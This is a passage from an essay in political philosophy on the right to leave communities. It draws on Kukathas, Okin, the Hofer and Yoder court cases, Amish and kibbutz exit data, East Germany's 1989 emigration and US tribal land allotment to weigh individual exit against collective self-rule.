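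These doubts weaken Alexander's claim that exit would restrain oppressors. He argues that factory owners who mistreated their workers would have to relent once the workers could leave for a factory they owned in common. This works only if enough workers would leave. His historical examples are Jews who left Eastern Europe, black Americans who left the South and gay people who moved to friendlier cities. These cases suggest that people will leave in large numbers to escape persecution, but not that they will move for slightly better laws, as they do in Tiebout's model. The right to leave would therefore probably do more to restrain oppressive governments than to improve mediocre ones.

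In August 2025, Alexander returned to the subject in *Should Strong Gods Bet On GDP?*, a reply to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Fukuyama had argued that a liberal society lets people form their own close communities. Alexander agreed in theory but guessed that fewer than 10 percent of Americans belonged to one. His examples included the Amish and the Free State Project, which recruited about 20,000 libertarians to move to New Hampshire.

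This time he mainly blamed a lack of money. Alexander lives on the same street as five other families from the rationalist community, a movement interested in clear reasoning and the future of AI. He says that many of its members already had technology jobs in the San Francisco area, and that some earned enough to choose their neighbours and support people who organized community life. He expects more such communities if AI one day frees most people from ordinary jobs. Some readers replied that the United States is already very rich but has weak communities, and that most people want the benefits of a close community without its burdens.

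Alexander answered that communities form in several ways. Medieval peasants had a community because they were stuck in their village, and Orthodox Jews, as he describes them, reproduce this in a modern society with high barriers to exit. Liberal communities bring together similar people, who stay because they would be less happy elsewhere. But he had rated the Amish ten out of ten for building a separate community, the ultra-Orthodox nine, and the rationalists five. If UniGov lowered the barriers to exit, it would weaken some of the communities he had rated highest.

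Alexander thinks a society whose communities lasted only one or two generations would be "perfectly fine" if new ones kept replacing them. He would suspect brainwashing if 99 percent of rationalists' children remained rationalists. Christiantopia's founders might disagree, since they presumably wanted their grandchildren to be Christians.

The replacements would also be hard to create. Alexander thinks that starting a close community is about as difficult as starting a company. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, ran a similar experiment in 2023 called Zuzalu, which brought about 200 people to Montenegro for two months. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), he reports that the temporary communities that followed tended to become shorter, smaller and more generic, until they were close to conferences. Their founders often began with plans for new forms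 of government and legal autonomy, but tended to drop them over time. Buterin thinks this made sense for short stays, because anyone who disliked how the organizers ran a community could start another. One offshoot, Vitalia, which focused on longevity, split in two. Because people could leave so easily, the organizers had little need to work out how to govern those who disagreed with them.

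## When a right to leave is real

The people who stayed at Zuzalu for two months presumably had homes to go back to, so they could leave easily. The farmer's daughter has lived in one house all her life, and whether she can leave depends on much more than whether her parents lock the door. Kukathas counts her as free as long as nobody holds her, because an authority that guaranteed more would have to override her parents' consciences. Most other writers on exit require more. Their conditions can be roughly ranked by how much an authority would have to do to enforce them.

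### From an unlocked door to a new home

The lowest standard on the scale is the absence of force. Enforcing only this requires a way for captives to call for help, and officers who can go in and free them. The enforcer can ignore what the household believes and how it divides the work.

William Galston thinks a liberal state should insist on a right of exit that is effective and not merely formal, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2002 book *Liberal Pluralism*. In 1995 he had set out four conditions for such a right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as knowledge, capacity, psychological independence and fitness.

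Knowledge means simply being aware that other ways of life exist. To show why it matters, Baccarini and Perhat invent a counterpart to Kukathas's contented Fatima. Meliha lives in a closed community where her husband makes almost every decision except what to cook and when to clean. She considers this outrageous but stays because she believes no community treats women differently. Nobody is holding her there, yet she lives in a way her conscience rejects. To help her, an enforcer has to get a true message past the community's leaders, through a broadcast, a visiting official or someone like UniGov's teacher. Even a short message means the community can no longer decide which ideas reach its members.

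Capacity is the ability to assess the alternatives. Baccarini and Perhat compare a person without it to a judge who condemns a defendant in good faith because an intelligence agency has hidden part of the evidence. They argue that her verdict follows the manipulators' conscience and not her own. A girl who has heard only that everyone in the capital is miserable is in a similar position. One visit from an official won't correct this. The enforcer needs to ensure that children get some years of schooling, set a curriculum, and send inspectors to check that teachers follow it.

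Psychological independence means that a person is free of pernicious brainwashing and can act on her own conclusions. Fagan explains why this is hard to secure by distinguishing three ways a culture can constrain its members. It can forbid an option, punish it, for example with banishment, or shape someone so thoroughly that choosing it would mean becoming a different person. Defenders of exit usually think of prohibitions and penalties, and Fagan thinks they overlook the constraint on identity.

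Fagan's evidence comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani wives in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. Dutch law allowed these women to divorce. But they had grown up believing that a wife owes her husband unconditional obedience and that marriage makes her a mature woman, and their parents often would not take them back because of the disgrace. One Hindu woman he quotes described her culture as "like blood coursing through every vein in my body", but in the same statement she called the honour it demanded of women false. She could evidently judge her culture for herself but found it hard to act on that judgment. A shelter might help a woman like her more than lessons in critical thinking, and outsiders can open one without entering her community.

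An enforcer that tries to produce independent minds directly has to decide which kinds of upbringing damage them, and a government can abuse that power. In Xinjiang, China, the authorities have barred Uighurs under eighteen from mosques and kept their language out of classrooms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Chinese state defends these measures partly as keeping young people's futures open. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child's right to an open future calls for an education that lets her choose among many ways of life. Restricting a religion does not obviously serve that purpose, since it closes one of those ways of life to her.

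Fitness is the ability to take part in another way of life. Baccarini and Perhat return to Meliha and suppose she now knows of better places. She would probably die on the journey without help, and if she arrived she would have no skills to live on. They hold the community responsible because its practices kept her from learning any. An enforcer would therefore have to make sure every child learned a widely spoken language and some kind of work that people elsewhere would pay for.

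One objection is that cultures disagree about what a decent life is, so nobody can say neutrally which skills a leaver needs. Baccarini and Perhat reply, following the political theorist Brian Barry, that people everywhere regard pain, hunger, imprisonment and mutilation as bad. They retell a dispute from India, where critics regretted that the end of smallpox had left the goddess Sittala Devi without a purpose. Her worshippers had prayed to her for protection from the disease, so they too preferred health. This reply works for a minimum standard, but an enforcer couldn't use it to decide whether fitness requires arithmetic or a university entrance exam.

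A person also needs money to leave, since a well-educated woman without it may still be unable to pay for a bus ticket or a month's rent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a much more demanding view, held by some philosophers, that people are free to leave a job only if they could refuse all work without severe hardship, which would require something like a guaranteed income. Unlike schooling, money can go directly from an outside authority to the leaver, without changing anything in the community she comes from.

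The last condition is a community that will admit her. Someone who leaves one state always ends up under another, which will accept her only if it finds her attractive or her need is great enough. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* argues that liberal democracies should supplement the right of exit with "entrance paths" into general society, designed for adults rather than children. An enforcer can provide these by running a place of its own that admits everyone, as UniGov does. Otherwise it has to make other communities take her in, which costs them some control over their membership even though they never mistreated her.

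### Okin's argument about girls

These conditions would be easier to meet if everyone in a community lacked them equally. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that they don't. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A right of exit protects a person only if she can realistically use it.
2. Many cultural and religious groups give girls less schooling than boys, or schooling that prepares them only for a domestic life.
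3. These groups tend to marry girls young, often to husbands their families choose, and a wife with children finds it much harder to go.
4. They also teach girls to be dependent and to defer to men, so that a life alone seems frightening or wrong.
5. The groups that do most of this are also those in which women have the most reason to leave.
6. Therefore the people who most need the right of exit are the least able to use it.

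The second, third and fourth premises are not true of every group. The Amish end formal schooling at the same age for boys and girls. Among Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, girls generally study more secular subjects than boys, who concentrate on religious texts, so a young man may be the one who lacks the skills for an outside job. The argument is strongest when the disadvantages combine, as when a girl leaves school at thirteen, marries at sixteen and has two children by nineteen. To keep exit open to her, an enforcer would have to regulate marriage as well as education.

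Okin thought better exits would not be enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she asked why women should have to choose between leaving a culture and submitting to it, when they could have a significant voice in how it works. A devout Catholic who wants women to hold office in the Church gains nothing from being free to leave, because the Church is what she cares about. But giving her that voice would mean telling the Church how to govern itself, which interferes with it more than helping her leave would.

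The legal philosopher Leslie Green reached a similar conclusion by comparing groups with states. In *Rights of Exit* (1998), he observes that churches, universities and families restrict their members in ways that would be plainly unjust if a state did so, and that members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". Few people would accept that answer from a government that banned newspapers but kept its borders open. Green therefore asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that group members need no other rights. This is clearly true of a chess club, but a woman whose family, job, home and religion all belong to one community may risk more by leaving it than by emigrating with her family.

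Kukathas returned to the subject of women and exit in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013). He had already given a reason for resisting stronger conditions in *The Liberal Archipelago*, which was that respecting freedom of conscience includes letting people reject it as a value. A community's leaders may sincerely believe that they have a duty to hold the group together and that dissenters are wrong. If the two sides can't agree, Kukathas would have them separate.

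Baccarini and Perhat answer that the two sides' claims of conscience differ in kind, because the dissenter wants to decide how she herself will live and the leaders want to decide that for her. They also ask why conscience would entitle the leaders to keep her ignorant and unskilled but not to lock her in, which Kukathas forbade in 1992. They argue that without schools or other institutions to support it, the right to leave is only the kind of freedom that the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre attributed even to a prisoner, who can still choose how to respond to his cell.

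That seems right as a criticism of Kukathas's claim that formal exit protects conscience, but it doesn't show that his rule is worse in practice, since his main worry is who would enforce a stronger one. Baccarini and Perhat accept that their proposal would stop some illiberal believers from living entirely by their consciences. They aim to protect conscience fairly because they think no society could protect it fully for everyone.

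### Expelled with nothing: *Hofer v. Hofer*

Kukathas admits that a right of exit does not settle the terms on which people separate. In the 1960s, a Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had taken up the teachings of the Radio Church of God. They sued for a share of the colony's assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada decided the case, *Hofer v. Hofer*, in 1970.

Hutterites may not own private property. Esau explains in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* (2003) that the colony holds its land and businesses in trust for all its members, most of whom live and work there from birth to death. A member who leaves or is expelled takes only his skills, unless the colony chooses to give him something. The men in *Hofer* had therefore lost their homes, their work and everything they had helped to build.

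The majority upheld the expulsions and held that the former members had no claim to a proportional share. It reasoned that farming and worship in a Hutterite colony are parts of one religious life, so a man who leaves the church can't remain a member of the farm. The members had also agreed to articles that left all property with the colony. A judge named Thurlow later applied the decision in an income tax appeal, ruling that colony members were entitled only to subsistence, not to the profits.

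Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented. He argued that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that no church may make rules that take this freedom away from its members. He thought it was nearly impossible for a Hutterite to change his beliefs, because he would lose everything he had. He also thought that the colony was not simply a church, because it owned a large farm.

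Pigeon and Kukathas disagree about whether a person who would lose too much by leaving is still free to leave. The majority didn't need to answer that question, because it relied on the members' agreement. But a young Hutterite who accepts the colony's terms already lives there and owns nothing, so he would lose almost as much by refusing them as by leaving later. His agreement is weaker evidence of consent than that of an outsider who sells a house to join.

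Fair procedure hasn't changed this outcome. In 1992 the same court set aside the expulsion of members from another Manitoba colony, Lakeside, because the colony had not given them adequate notice. Esau reports that the colony then gave proper notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the new expulsions and confirmed that the men had no right to any of the assets, although they had lived there all their lives.

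Hutterites have divided property when whole factions separated. In the 1990s, one branch of their church split into two groups, each of which ended up with about half of Manitoba's hundred or so colonies. To stop the lawsuits, the leaders agreed to divide the assets of several disputed colonies in proportion to the number of members on each side. A faction large enough to threaten years of litigation obtained a share of the property, which an individual could not. U.S. courts faced with the same schism refused to rule on who owned the property because that would have meant deciding a religious dispute.

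A court could help people like the *Hofer* plaintiffs without dividing the farm. It could order the colony to pay a departing member enough for a year's rent and training, perhaps in proportion to the years he had worked. Even a modest payment would overrule the Hutterites' belief that nobody owns a separate share. If the government paid instead, the colony could keep both its property and its doctrine, but outsiders would bear a cost that the colony's rules created.

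### Two years of school: *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The men in *Hofer* were adults, but in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the United States Supreme Court had to decide how much schooling a community could withhold from its children. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller, who were Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy, a Conservative Amish Mennonite, refused to send their children after eighth grade. The children were fourteen and fifteen, as Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* notes. The parents believed that high school would draw them into a worldly life and endanger their salvation.

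The court ruled for the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that work on the farm and in the home trained Amish teenagers well for Amish life, and he thought one or two more years in a classroom would add little. He also thought that children who later left would have habits of hard work and self-reliance useful to employers anywhere, and he found nothing in the evidence to suggest that leavers became a burden on others.

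Burger was probably right that an Amish teenager could find work outside the community, but the range of work would be narrow. Someone who stops school at fourteen has no high school diploma and would need several more years of study before she could train as a nurse or an engineer. Some of her teachers may have had no more schooling themselves. Alongside a 1972 photograph, the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* reports a remark by an Amish teacher in Delaware who had also stopped at eighth grade. She said that a simple life required nothing more, which was true of the life she expected her pupils to lead.

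The ruling alone did not cause all of this. Wisconsin would have let any child leave school at sixteen without a diploma, so the parents won an exemption from about two years of school. Those years matter partly because a pupil who is already in high school at sixteen can simply carry on, and partly because she would have spent them among people who were not Amish. High school would have helped a child leave the community, but the parents objected to it because they thought that being among outsiders would also make her want to leave.

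Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the court had weighed the parents' religious beliefs and the state's interests but not the children's views. According to Legal Dictionary's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, he favored sending the case back to find out what the children wanted. Only Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified about her own beliefs, and because she agreed with her father, Douglas joined the judgment in his case. He pointed out that a child who wanted to become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with Amish tradition.

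Asking the children is better than ignoring them, but a fourteen-year-old who has never attended high school can't easily say whether she would benefit from it, and living with her parents may influence her answer. Feinberg's right to an open future avoids this problem because it requires adults to preserve options she may want later, regardless of what she wants now. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro give another reason for keeping her in school. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their view, Amish children will also be American citizens, and leaving after eighth grade may keep them from learning what that role requires.

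Philosophers have looked for a less demanding aim than full autonomy. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes that schools give students a reasonable ability to leave their communities if membership becomes too painful, without trying to make them choose their beliefs rationally. A school with this aim could teach the farmer's daughter how people elsewhere live and work, and let her parents say whether those people live rightly. Her parents would still object to some lessons, but to fewer than if the school aimed at full autonomy.

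### What leaving rates can show

At sixteen, Amish teenagers may enter a period called rumspringa, or "running around", which lasts a year or more. According to Mazie (2005) in *Consenting Adults?*, the church's rules do not bind them during this time, and they can try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to be baptized. Nobody becomes a member of the church without expressly agreeing to it.

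The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, which studies Amish and related groups, estimates that about 85 percent of Amish children eventually join the church. Researchers often follow people born in the same decade through the directories that Amish settlements publish, which list families and their children. These directories can miss families who left altogether. The rate also varies between settlements and affiliations, so a figure from one county may not hold in the next.

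Departures from other communities are harder to count. Young Hutterite men often go away to work for a while and then return, so a tally of departures overstates how many leave for good. Surveys of ultra-Orthodox Jews can compare how people say they grew up with how they live now, but the result depends on whether someone who moves to a less strict kind of Orthodoxy counts as having left. Support groups for former members know a good deal about why people leave, but they can't supply a leaving rate because they seldom meet the people who stayed. Any count that treats expulsions like the ones in *Hofer* as departures also includes people who didn't choose to leave.

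Even a perfect count of the members who leave would not measure how many wanted to. Let *g* be what a member would gain by living elsewhere, and *c* the burden of leaving. She leaves if *g* is greater than *c*. If *g* is above zero but below *c*, she would rather live elsewhere but stays, so the leaving rate is the same as if she were happy at home. If 15 members in every 100 leave, the other 85 may all be content, or 50 of them may want to live elsewhere but find the burden of leaving too great.

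A low exit rate is therefore poor evidence of either contentment or captivity. Fagan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that apparent consent does not make an arrangement legitimate when people lack the ability or opportunity to do anything else. But few Americans move to Canada for its policies, as Alexander observed, and nobody infers that the United States is holding them captive. People everywhere tend to stay near their families and keep the religion they grew up with.

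How the departure rate changes when leaving becomes easier or harder would be more informative than the rate itself. Suppose a charity began offering rent and job training to anyone who left a community. If departures rose from 15 to 50 in every 100, lack of money had probably kept many people there, but if they rose only to 17, most of those who had stayed probably had other reasons. Among the Amish, leaving becomes harder after baptism, because they generally shun people who leave after it but not those who never join. A woman who declines baptism at twenty can still eat with her parents, but one who is baptized and leaves at thirty may not be able to. The high proportion who join is therefore better evidence of how Amish life looks to people of twenty than of how many members would still choose it ten years later.

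None of this measures how upbringing affects *g*. A child taught that the outside world is damned will expect to gain little from it, and she may be sincere when she says she wants to stay. Rumspringa doesn't fully correct for this, since a year of cars and parties is a poor sample of life outside, especially for someone who left school at fourteen.

### Before and after she asks to leave

Mazie concludes from the Amish case that liberals who emphasise toleration vastly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, and that those who emphasise autonomy fail to see how much intervention it would take to provide one. He doubts that exit can serve as the test of which communities a liberal state should accommodate.

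The philosopher Michael Otsuka tried to combine demanding exit rights with an archipelago of self-governing societies. As Baccarini and Perhat explain, he would let even a theocracy govern itself, provided it educated its young people to choose rationally among societies and made them able to leave without harm to their wellbeing. He would also reject inequalities between societies in people's opportunities for welfare. Otsuka admits that these duties could threaten the survival of illiberal communities, since members who can easily leave may do so, and those who stay may change the community's beliefs.

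Baccarini and Perhat conclude that Otsuka's archipelago would be unstable. The leaders of a theocracy have strong reason to neglect duties that endanger it, and may think it right to do so. A central authority would therefore have to make them comply, which would require power over schools and welfare in every community. They ask how such an authority would differ from the liberal state that Otsuka wanted to avoid. They prefer to have that state openly, with a constitution that defines its powers.

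An enforcer intrudes most on self-rule when it secures knowledge, capacity, independence and fitness, because people acquire these mainly in childhood, at home and at school. It intrudes less when it provides money, shelter, adult education and a place to live, because these can wait until someone asks for them and can be provided outside the community's borders. If the farmer's daughter goes to the authorities at nineteen, they can offer her a room, an allowance and evening classes without visiting the farm. The same offer wouldn't help Meliha, because she doesn't know there is anywhere else to go. To reach her, an enforcer has to enter the community before she asks, and to give her daughter the skills to leave, it has to begin while the girl is still a child.

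## What leaving does to a group's power to rule itself

If the farmer's daughter accepts the room, the allowance and the evening classes, her parents lose a child and a worker, and the town loses someone who might have voted and paid taxes there for fifty years. One departure hardly matters to the town, but a guarantee of exit applies to everyone. If all residents can leave that easily, their council may struggle to carry out any decision that many of them dislike.

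If leaving weakens a group's power to rule itself, individuals could lose as well as the group. Binder (1992) argues in *The Case for Self-Determination* that people can define and advance their moral ends only by acting together, and that this justifies forming political communities with others who share those ends. For example, a person who wants to live without private property can't do much about it alone.

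### When the outvoted can always leave

The argument that universal exit destroys collective self-rule runs as follows:

1. A group rules itself only if its decisions bind members who voted against them.
2. If members can always leave at no cost, the group's decisions bind only those who agree with them.
3. A group that binds only those who agree with it does not rule itself.
4. Therefore, if everyone can always leave at no cost, no group rules itself.

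A group needs some way to hold its members to decisions, even ones they supported, and free exit threatens this power too. Some groups, such as Quaker meetings, seem to rule themselves without binding a minority, because they take no vote and look for a decision that everyone present can accept. But agreement alone doesn't get a flood wall built, since every household in a town may want one and still prefer that the others pay for it.

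Even someone who can move at no expense usually loses something by leaving, because she gives up the community itself. Let *b* be the burden that a decision places on a member who opposes it, *s* how much more she values living in the town than in the best other place that would take her, and *c* the burden of moving there. She will stay and comply as long as *b* is less than *s* + *c*. Suppose the town is worth 500 a month more to her than anywhere else, and the council raises her taxes by 200 a month over her objections. She will stay and pay the tax even if moving costs her nothing.

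A guarantee of exit lowers *c*, perhaps to zero, but leaves *s* unchanged, so it limits the majority's power over her but does not end it. That power disappears only if *s* is also zero, meaning that she could live equally well elsewhere. Residents always can in Tiebout's severe model, where the supply of towns is infinite, but a woman whose friends, church and elderly mother are all in one town seldom can. The majority can therefore impose the most on the residents who are most attached to the place.

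Departures can still undo a decision step by step. Suppose the thousand households paying for the flood wall can move at no expense. If *s* is only 900 for two hundred of them, they leave rather than pay their share of 1,000, and, as before, everyone else's share rises to 1,250. If *s* is 1,200 for another two hundred, they leave too, and the remaining six hundred must pay about 1,667 each. The council may have to abandon a wall that eight hundred households were willing to pay 1,000 each to build.

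A group that binds only those who agree to belong can still rule itself, because its members need not agree to each decision. The claim that it can't confuses these two kinds of agreement. A monk may think the abbot is wrong to sell the orchard but help clear it because he wants to stay in the monastery. Free exit ensures only that the monks agree to belong, and a monastery whose members carry out decisions they dislike is governing itself in any ordinary sense. Its membership might still change too fast for it to govern anything, as in the case of the three people whose circular preferences kept them moving.

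A more hostile reply is that a group does not rule itself if its members stay only because they are prevented from leaving. Patten partly supports this view by requiring a self-determining people to have democratic or otherwise inclusive institutions. A regime that ignores its subjects and stops them from leaving fails this condition, even if it is fully independent.

But the reply goes too far if it treats everything that makes leaving hard as a barrier. People who stay in a town because they have friends there or like its schools are not captives. It matters who made leaving hard and why, so a border wall built to keep people in is different from a friendship. Property that members hold in common is harder to classify, because it benefits those who stay but also makes leaving expensive.

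### Who left the kibbutz

Israel's kibbutzim held their members to an unusually demanding rule but let anyone leave. Socialist Jewish immigrants founded the first kibbutz in 1910 and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. Members pooled their earnings and divided them equally, so an engineer received the same budget as a dishwasher. The engineer could move to Tel Aviv whenever she liked and keep what she earned there.

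*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) explains how equal sharing in a kibbutz could last by treating the kibbutz as a form of insurance. The founders were young and didn't yet know which of them would prosper and which would fall ill. They gave all their property to the kibbutz and agreed to share equally. Those who turned out to be highly productive had a reason to leave, but they would lose their share of the common property if they did.

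In a simplified version of his model, half the members could earn 100 outside and the other half 60. Sharing their earnings gives everyone 80, and the common property adds an amount *K* per person. The high earners do at least as well by staying only if 80 + *K* is 100 or more, so *K* must be at least 20. In general, *K* must be at least half the gap between high and low earnings.

If *K* is only 10, an equal share is 90, and the high earners leave for 100. The kibbutz can keep them by giving them 100 each and everyone else 80. If it insists on equality, they leave. The remaining members then earn 60 each and share the leavers' property as well as their own, which again gives them 80 each. A kibbutz with free exit can therefore share equally and keep everyone only if it is rich enough.

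Abramitzky (2009), in *The effect of redistribution on migration*, followed a representative sample of Israelis from the 1983 census to the 1995 census, when the kibbutzim still shared equally. Of 1,577 kibbutz members aged 21 to 54 in 1983, 343 had left by 1995. Members with at least a high school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave. Those in highly skilled occupations were over 8 points more likely to leave, and those in low-skilled occupations were over 9 points less likely. The members who left were also more skilled than people who moved away from other rural areas, so the attraction of city jobs doesn't fully explain the pattern.

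Nearly four in five kibbutz members stayed, partly because property was held in common. Members had no house or savings of their own and nothing to inherit from their parents. As Abramitzky said in Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". For many years, kibbutzim also discouraged members from going to university and even from taking the national school-leaving exams, which limited the jobs they could get elsewhere.

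In the late 1980s, many kibbutzim suddenly became much poorer. They had borrowed heavily to enlarge apartments and improve dining halls and swimming pools, and high inflation had made the loans easy to repay. In 1985 the government introduced an anti-inflation programme that linked loans to prices and raised interest rates. A kibbutz's debt then depended largely on when it had borrowed. The kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts, but new regulations ended that system and left each to rely on its own resources.

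Luck had made some kibbutzim poorer than others, which gave Abramitzky something close to an experiment. He compared 184 kibbutzim, about 70 percent of the total. An average kibbutz had about a 14 percent chance of keeping full equal sharing, while one that was richer by one standard deviation had about 26 percent. Richer kibbutzim had also lost fewer members during the period when every kibbutz still shared equally.

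Socialist commitment also made a difference, but less than wealth did. Wealth alone accounted for 14 percent of the variation in equality, ideology alone for 6 percent, and the two together for 17 percent, so most of the variation had other causes. Luck may not explain all of the debt, and managers who borrowed recklessly may also have made members less willing to share.

By 2004, about 15 percent of kibbutzim still shared everything equally. Most of the others let members keep part of their earnings and used the rest to fund a safety net. NBER's *Investment in Schooling Responds to Changes in Returns* compares the old system to a 100 percent tax on higher earnings. The Forward's *Why the Idea of an Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always a Myth* cites Hatzerim, which made its fortune from irrigation equipment, as a kibbutz rich enough to sustain equal sharing.

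The kibbutzim survived free exit, chose their own reforms and still redistribute income among their members. But after the debt crisis, the common property was no longer valuable enough to keep the most productive members (in the earlier terms, *s* fell). Because those members could leave, the kibbutzim lost the power to make them share everything. Someone who thinks equal sharing was the whole point of a kibbutz will say that it lost control of the decision that mattered most.

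Whether members of the old kibbutzim were captives depends partly on their generation. The founders knew what they would forfeit by leaving, but their children, like the Hutterites in *Hofer*, were born into the arrangement. The children still benefited from the common property, which paid for homes, pools and security in old age. Discouraging them from studying is harder to defend than the common property, because it left them with worse alternatives to staying.

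### "We're staying here"

Hirschman originally treated exit and voice mainly as rivals, because the members who care most about an organisation's decline may be the first to leave, and then nobody remains to complain. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), he reconsidered this view in light of the 1989 revolution, when East Germans fled and protested at the same time.

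For most of its history, East Germany's government had used emigration to weaken opposition at home. After it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, people needed a permit to leave. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* draws on more than 20,000 pages of applications from the state archives. Active opponents were more likely to receive permission, although the authorities also punished people for applying, which discouraged all but the most determined. Leaving was also easier for pensioners and harder for professionals.

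Letting critics leave worked for a while. A reform in late 1983 led an additional 65,200 people to emigrate, and crime then fell in the counties that had lost the most people. But several years later, illegal attempts to cross the border rose in the same counties, where people had seen neighbours make trouble and receive permits to leave.

In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and large numbers of East Germans began to escape through it. In Leipzig, people who wanted to emigrate gathered outside the Nikolaikirche, a church that held Monday meetings, and chanted "We want out". *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* quotes Hirschman's account of the response. On 4 September someone shouted "I'm staying here", and a week later a crowd took it up as "We're staying here". Leipzig activists later told Hirschman that the slogan could also mean "You won't get rid of us".

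Flight and protest together brought down the East German government. Hirschman credited the Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack with pointing out that these events contradicted Hirschman's own model to the extent that it treated exit (leaving) and voice (protest) as rivals. Pfaff argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point, something that helps people act together when they can't openly organise.

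East Germany is weaker evidence about a world where everyone may leave. Its government had forbidden emigration, so leaving was an act of defiance, whereas a Swiss family can move to another canton without defying or embarrassing anyone. East Germans also had a larger and richer German state next door that regarded them as its citizens.

Many of those who had said they were staying hoped to reform East Germany, but they also did not get what they wanted. Emigration continued after the Wall opened, and the country had to bring its elections forward from May to March 1990. Voters gave power to a conservative coalition that promised rapid unification, and the state ceased to exist that October. People had listened to the reformers because others were leaving, but the continued departures left the reformers too little time to rebuild the country. Still, East Germans voted for the parties that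 ended their separate state, so they were exercising self-determination as well as giving it up.

### Exit as a form of power

Some political theorists regard exit as a power that ordinary people hold over their rulers. In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), Mark Warren argues that leaders find it harder to ignore or mistreat people who can leave, so the option to leave can protect even members who stay. Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) applies this idea to the republican tradition, which defines freedom as not living under anyone's arbitrary power. An employer, a husband or a local government has little such power over someone who can easily leave, so Taylor wants public policy to make leaving affordable.

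Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* shows how exit and voice can work together. Leaders can change a policy to stop members from leaving, and voice gives members a share of what both sides gain by avoiding exit. Suppose a town would lose 300 a year if a family left, and a concession costing 100 a year would be just enough to keep it. Leaders who needn't consult anyone will concede 100, which leaves the town 200 better off than if the family had gone. If the family has a say, it might also obtain half of that 200. A family that could never leave would have much less to bargain with, because the town would lose nothing by refusing.

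If Warren and Taylor are right, free exit takes away some of a majority's power to mistreat people, which few defenders of self-rule would want to keep. But it also restrains good uses of power, and it gives people very unequal influence. The kibbutzim changed their pay to keep their most productive members. An elderly dishwasher had the same vote as an engineer, but the kibbutzim had no such reason to fear losing him, and his departure might even have saved them money. A threat to leave gives a member influence only to the extent that the others would lose by his departure, as with the doctor in Nozick's imagined villages.

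In *Exit and Voice*, the anarchist writer Carson objects to designs that offer people only exit. He argues that some things, such as workplaces, small electricity grids and shared housing, need a single policy however freely a society organises itself. Without voice, the owner sets that policy and everyone else can "either submit or leave". One of his targets is Patchwork, Curtis Yarvin's plan in which joint-stock companies would govern thousands of small countries "without regard to the residents' opinions".

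Yarvin could answer that companies competing for residents would have to treat them well. This seems most plausible for people with valuable skills and few ties, because many companies would want them and they could easily move. A company could charge a resident with strong local ties almost as much as *s* + *c* before she would leave, and she would have no vote with which to oppose the charge. Carson does not object to exit. He would let people coordinate without permission wherever they can and have them decide democratically wherever they need a common policy.

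Exit is also part of how members control a group. In *Members Only*, Axelsen examines the argument that states may exclude immigrants because the members of any association must be able to decide who belongs to it. He replies that people also need to be able to refuse membership, to leave, and to form new associations with others who want to join them. Someone whom a church turns away in a liberal country can start another church, but hardly anyone can start another country, and few people can give up their citizenship without acquiring a new one. Under these conditions, Axelsen argues, exclusion protects people who are happy with the state they were born into at the expense of people who aren't.

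By the same reasoning, residents of a town that may turn newcomers away but never lets anyone leave have only partial control over whom they live with. Free exit would add to their control, at least until so many had left that the rest had little to govern. Axelsen's argument also counts against an archipelago where everyone may leave but nobody can found a new community, since people could then choose only among groups that others had made.

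### Dividing tribal land

A group keeps its land when members leave, but a reformer who wanted to help them leave might propose dividing it into shares that each member could sell. The United States divided tribal land this way for nearly half a century, but to assimilate Native Americans, not to give them a choice.

Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the government broke up reservations that tribes had held in common. It typically assigned 160 acres to each head of a family and smaller parcels to others. The government was to hold each parcel in trust for twenty-five years, after which the owner could sell it. It classed much of the remaining land as surplus and opened it to settlers. Tribes and their members held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

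Congress could impose allotment without a tribe's consent, and families who preferred common ownership could not keep it. Allotment was also not exit, because many of the people who lost land never left the reservation. The 90 million acres lost therefore do not measure how much land people would have sold if they had been free to choose. Roughly two-thirds was land that tribes ceded or that the government sold as surplus. Most of the rest was lost after individuals received their parcels, and many of them sold because they were poor, owed taxes or had been defrauded.

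Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, lists changes to tribal property rules among government attempts to assimilate indigenous peoples. Others on his list are taking children from their parents, banning languages and, in the 1950s, declaring that certain tribes no longer existed. He calls the results "absolutely disastrous".

Allotment shows what can happen when a collective right becomes many individual ones. While a tribe owns a valley, its members can decide together where cattle graze and whether outsiders may settle. Once a hundred families each own a parcel, any of them can sell to an outsider without asking the others. Ten sales may be enough to break up the pasture, even if the other ninety families want to keep it. Those ninety keep their own parcels but lose the power to decide how the valley is used, and they can't recover that power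 unless the new owners agree to sell.

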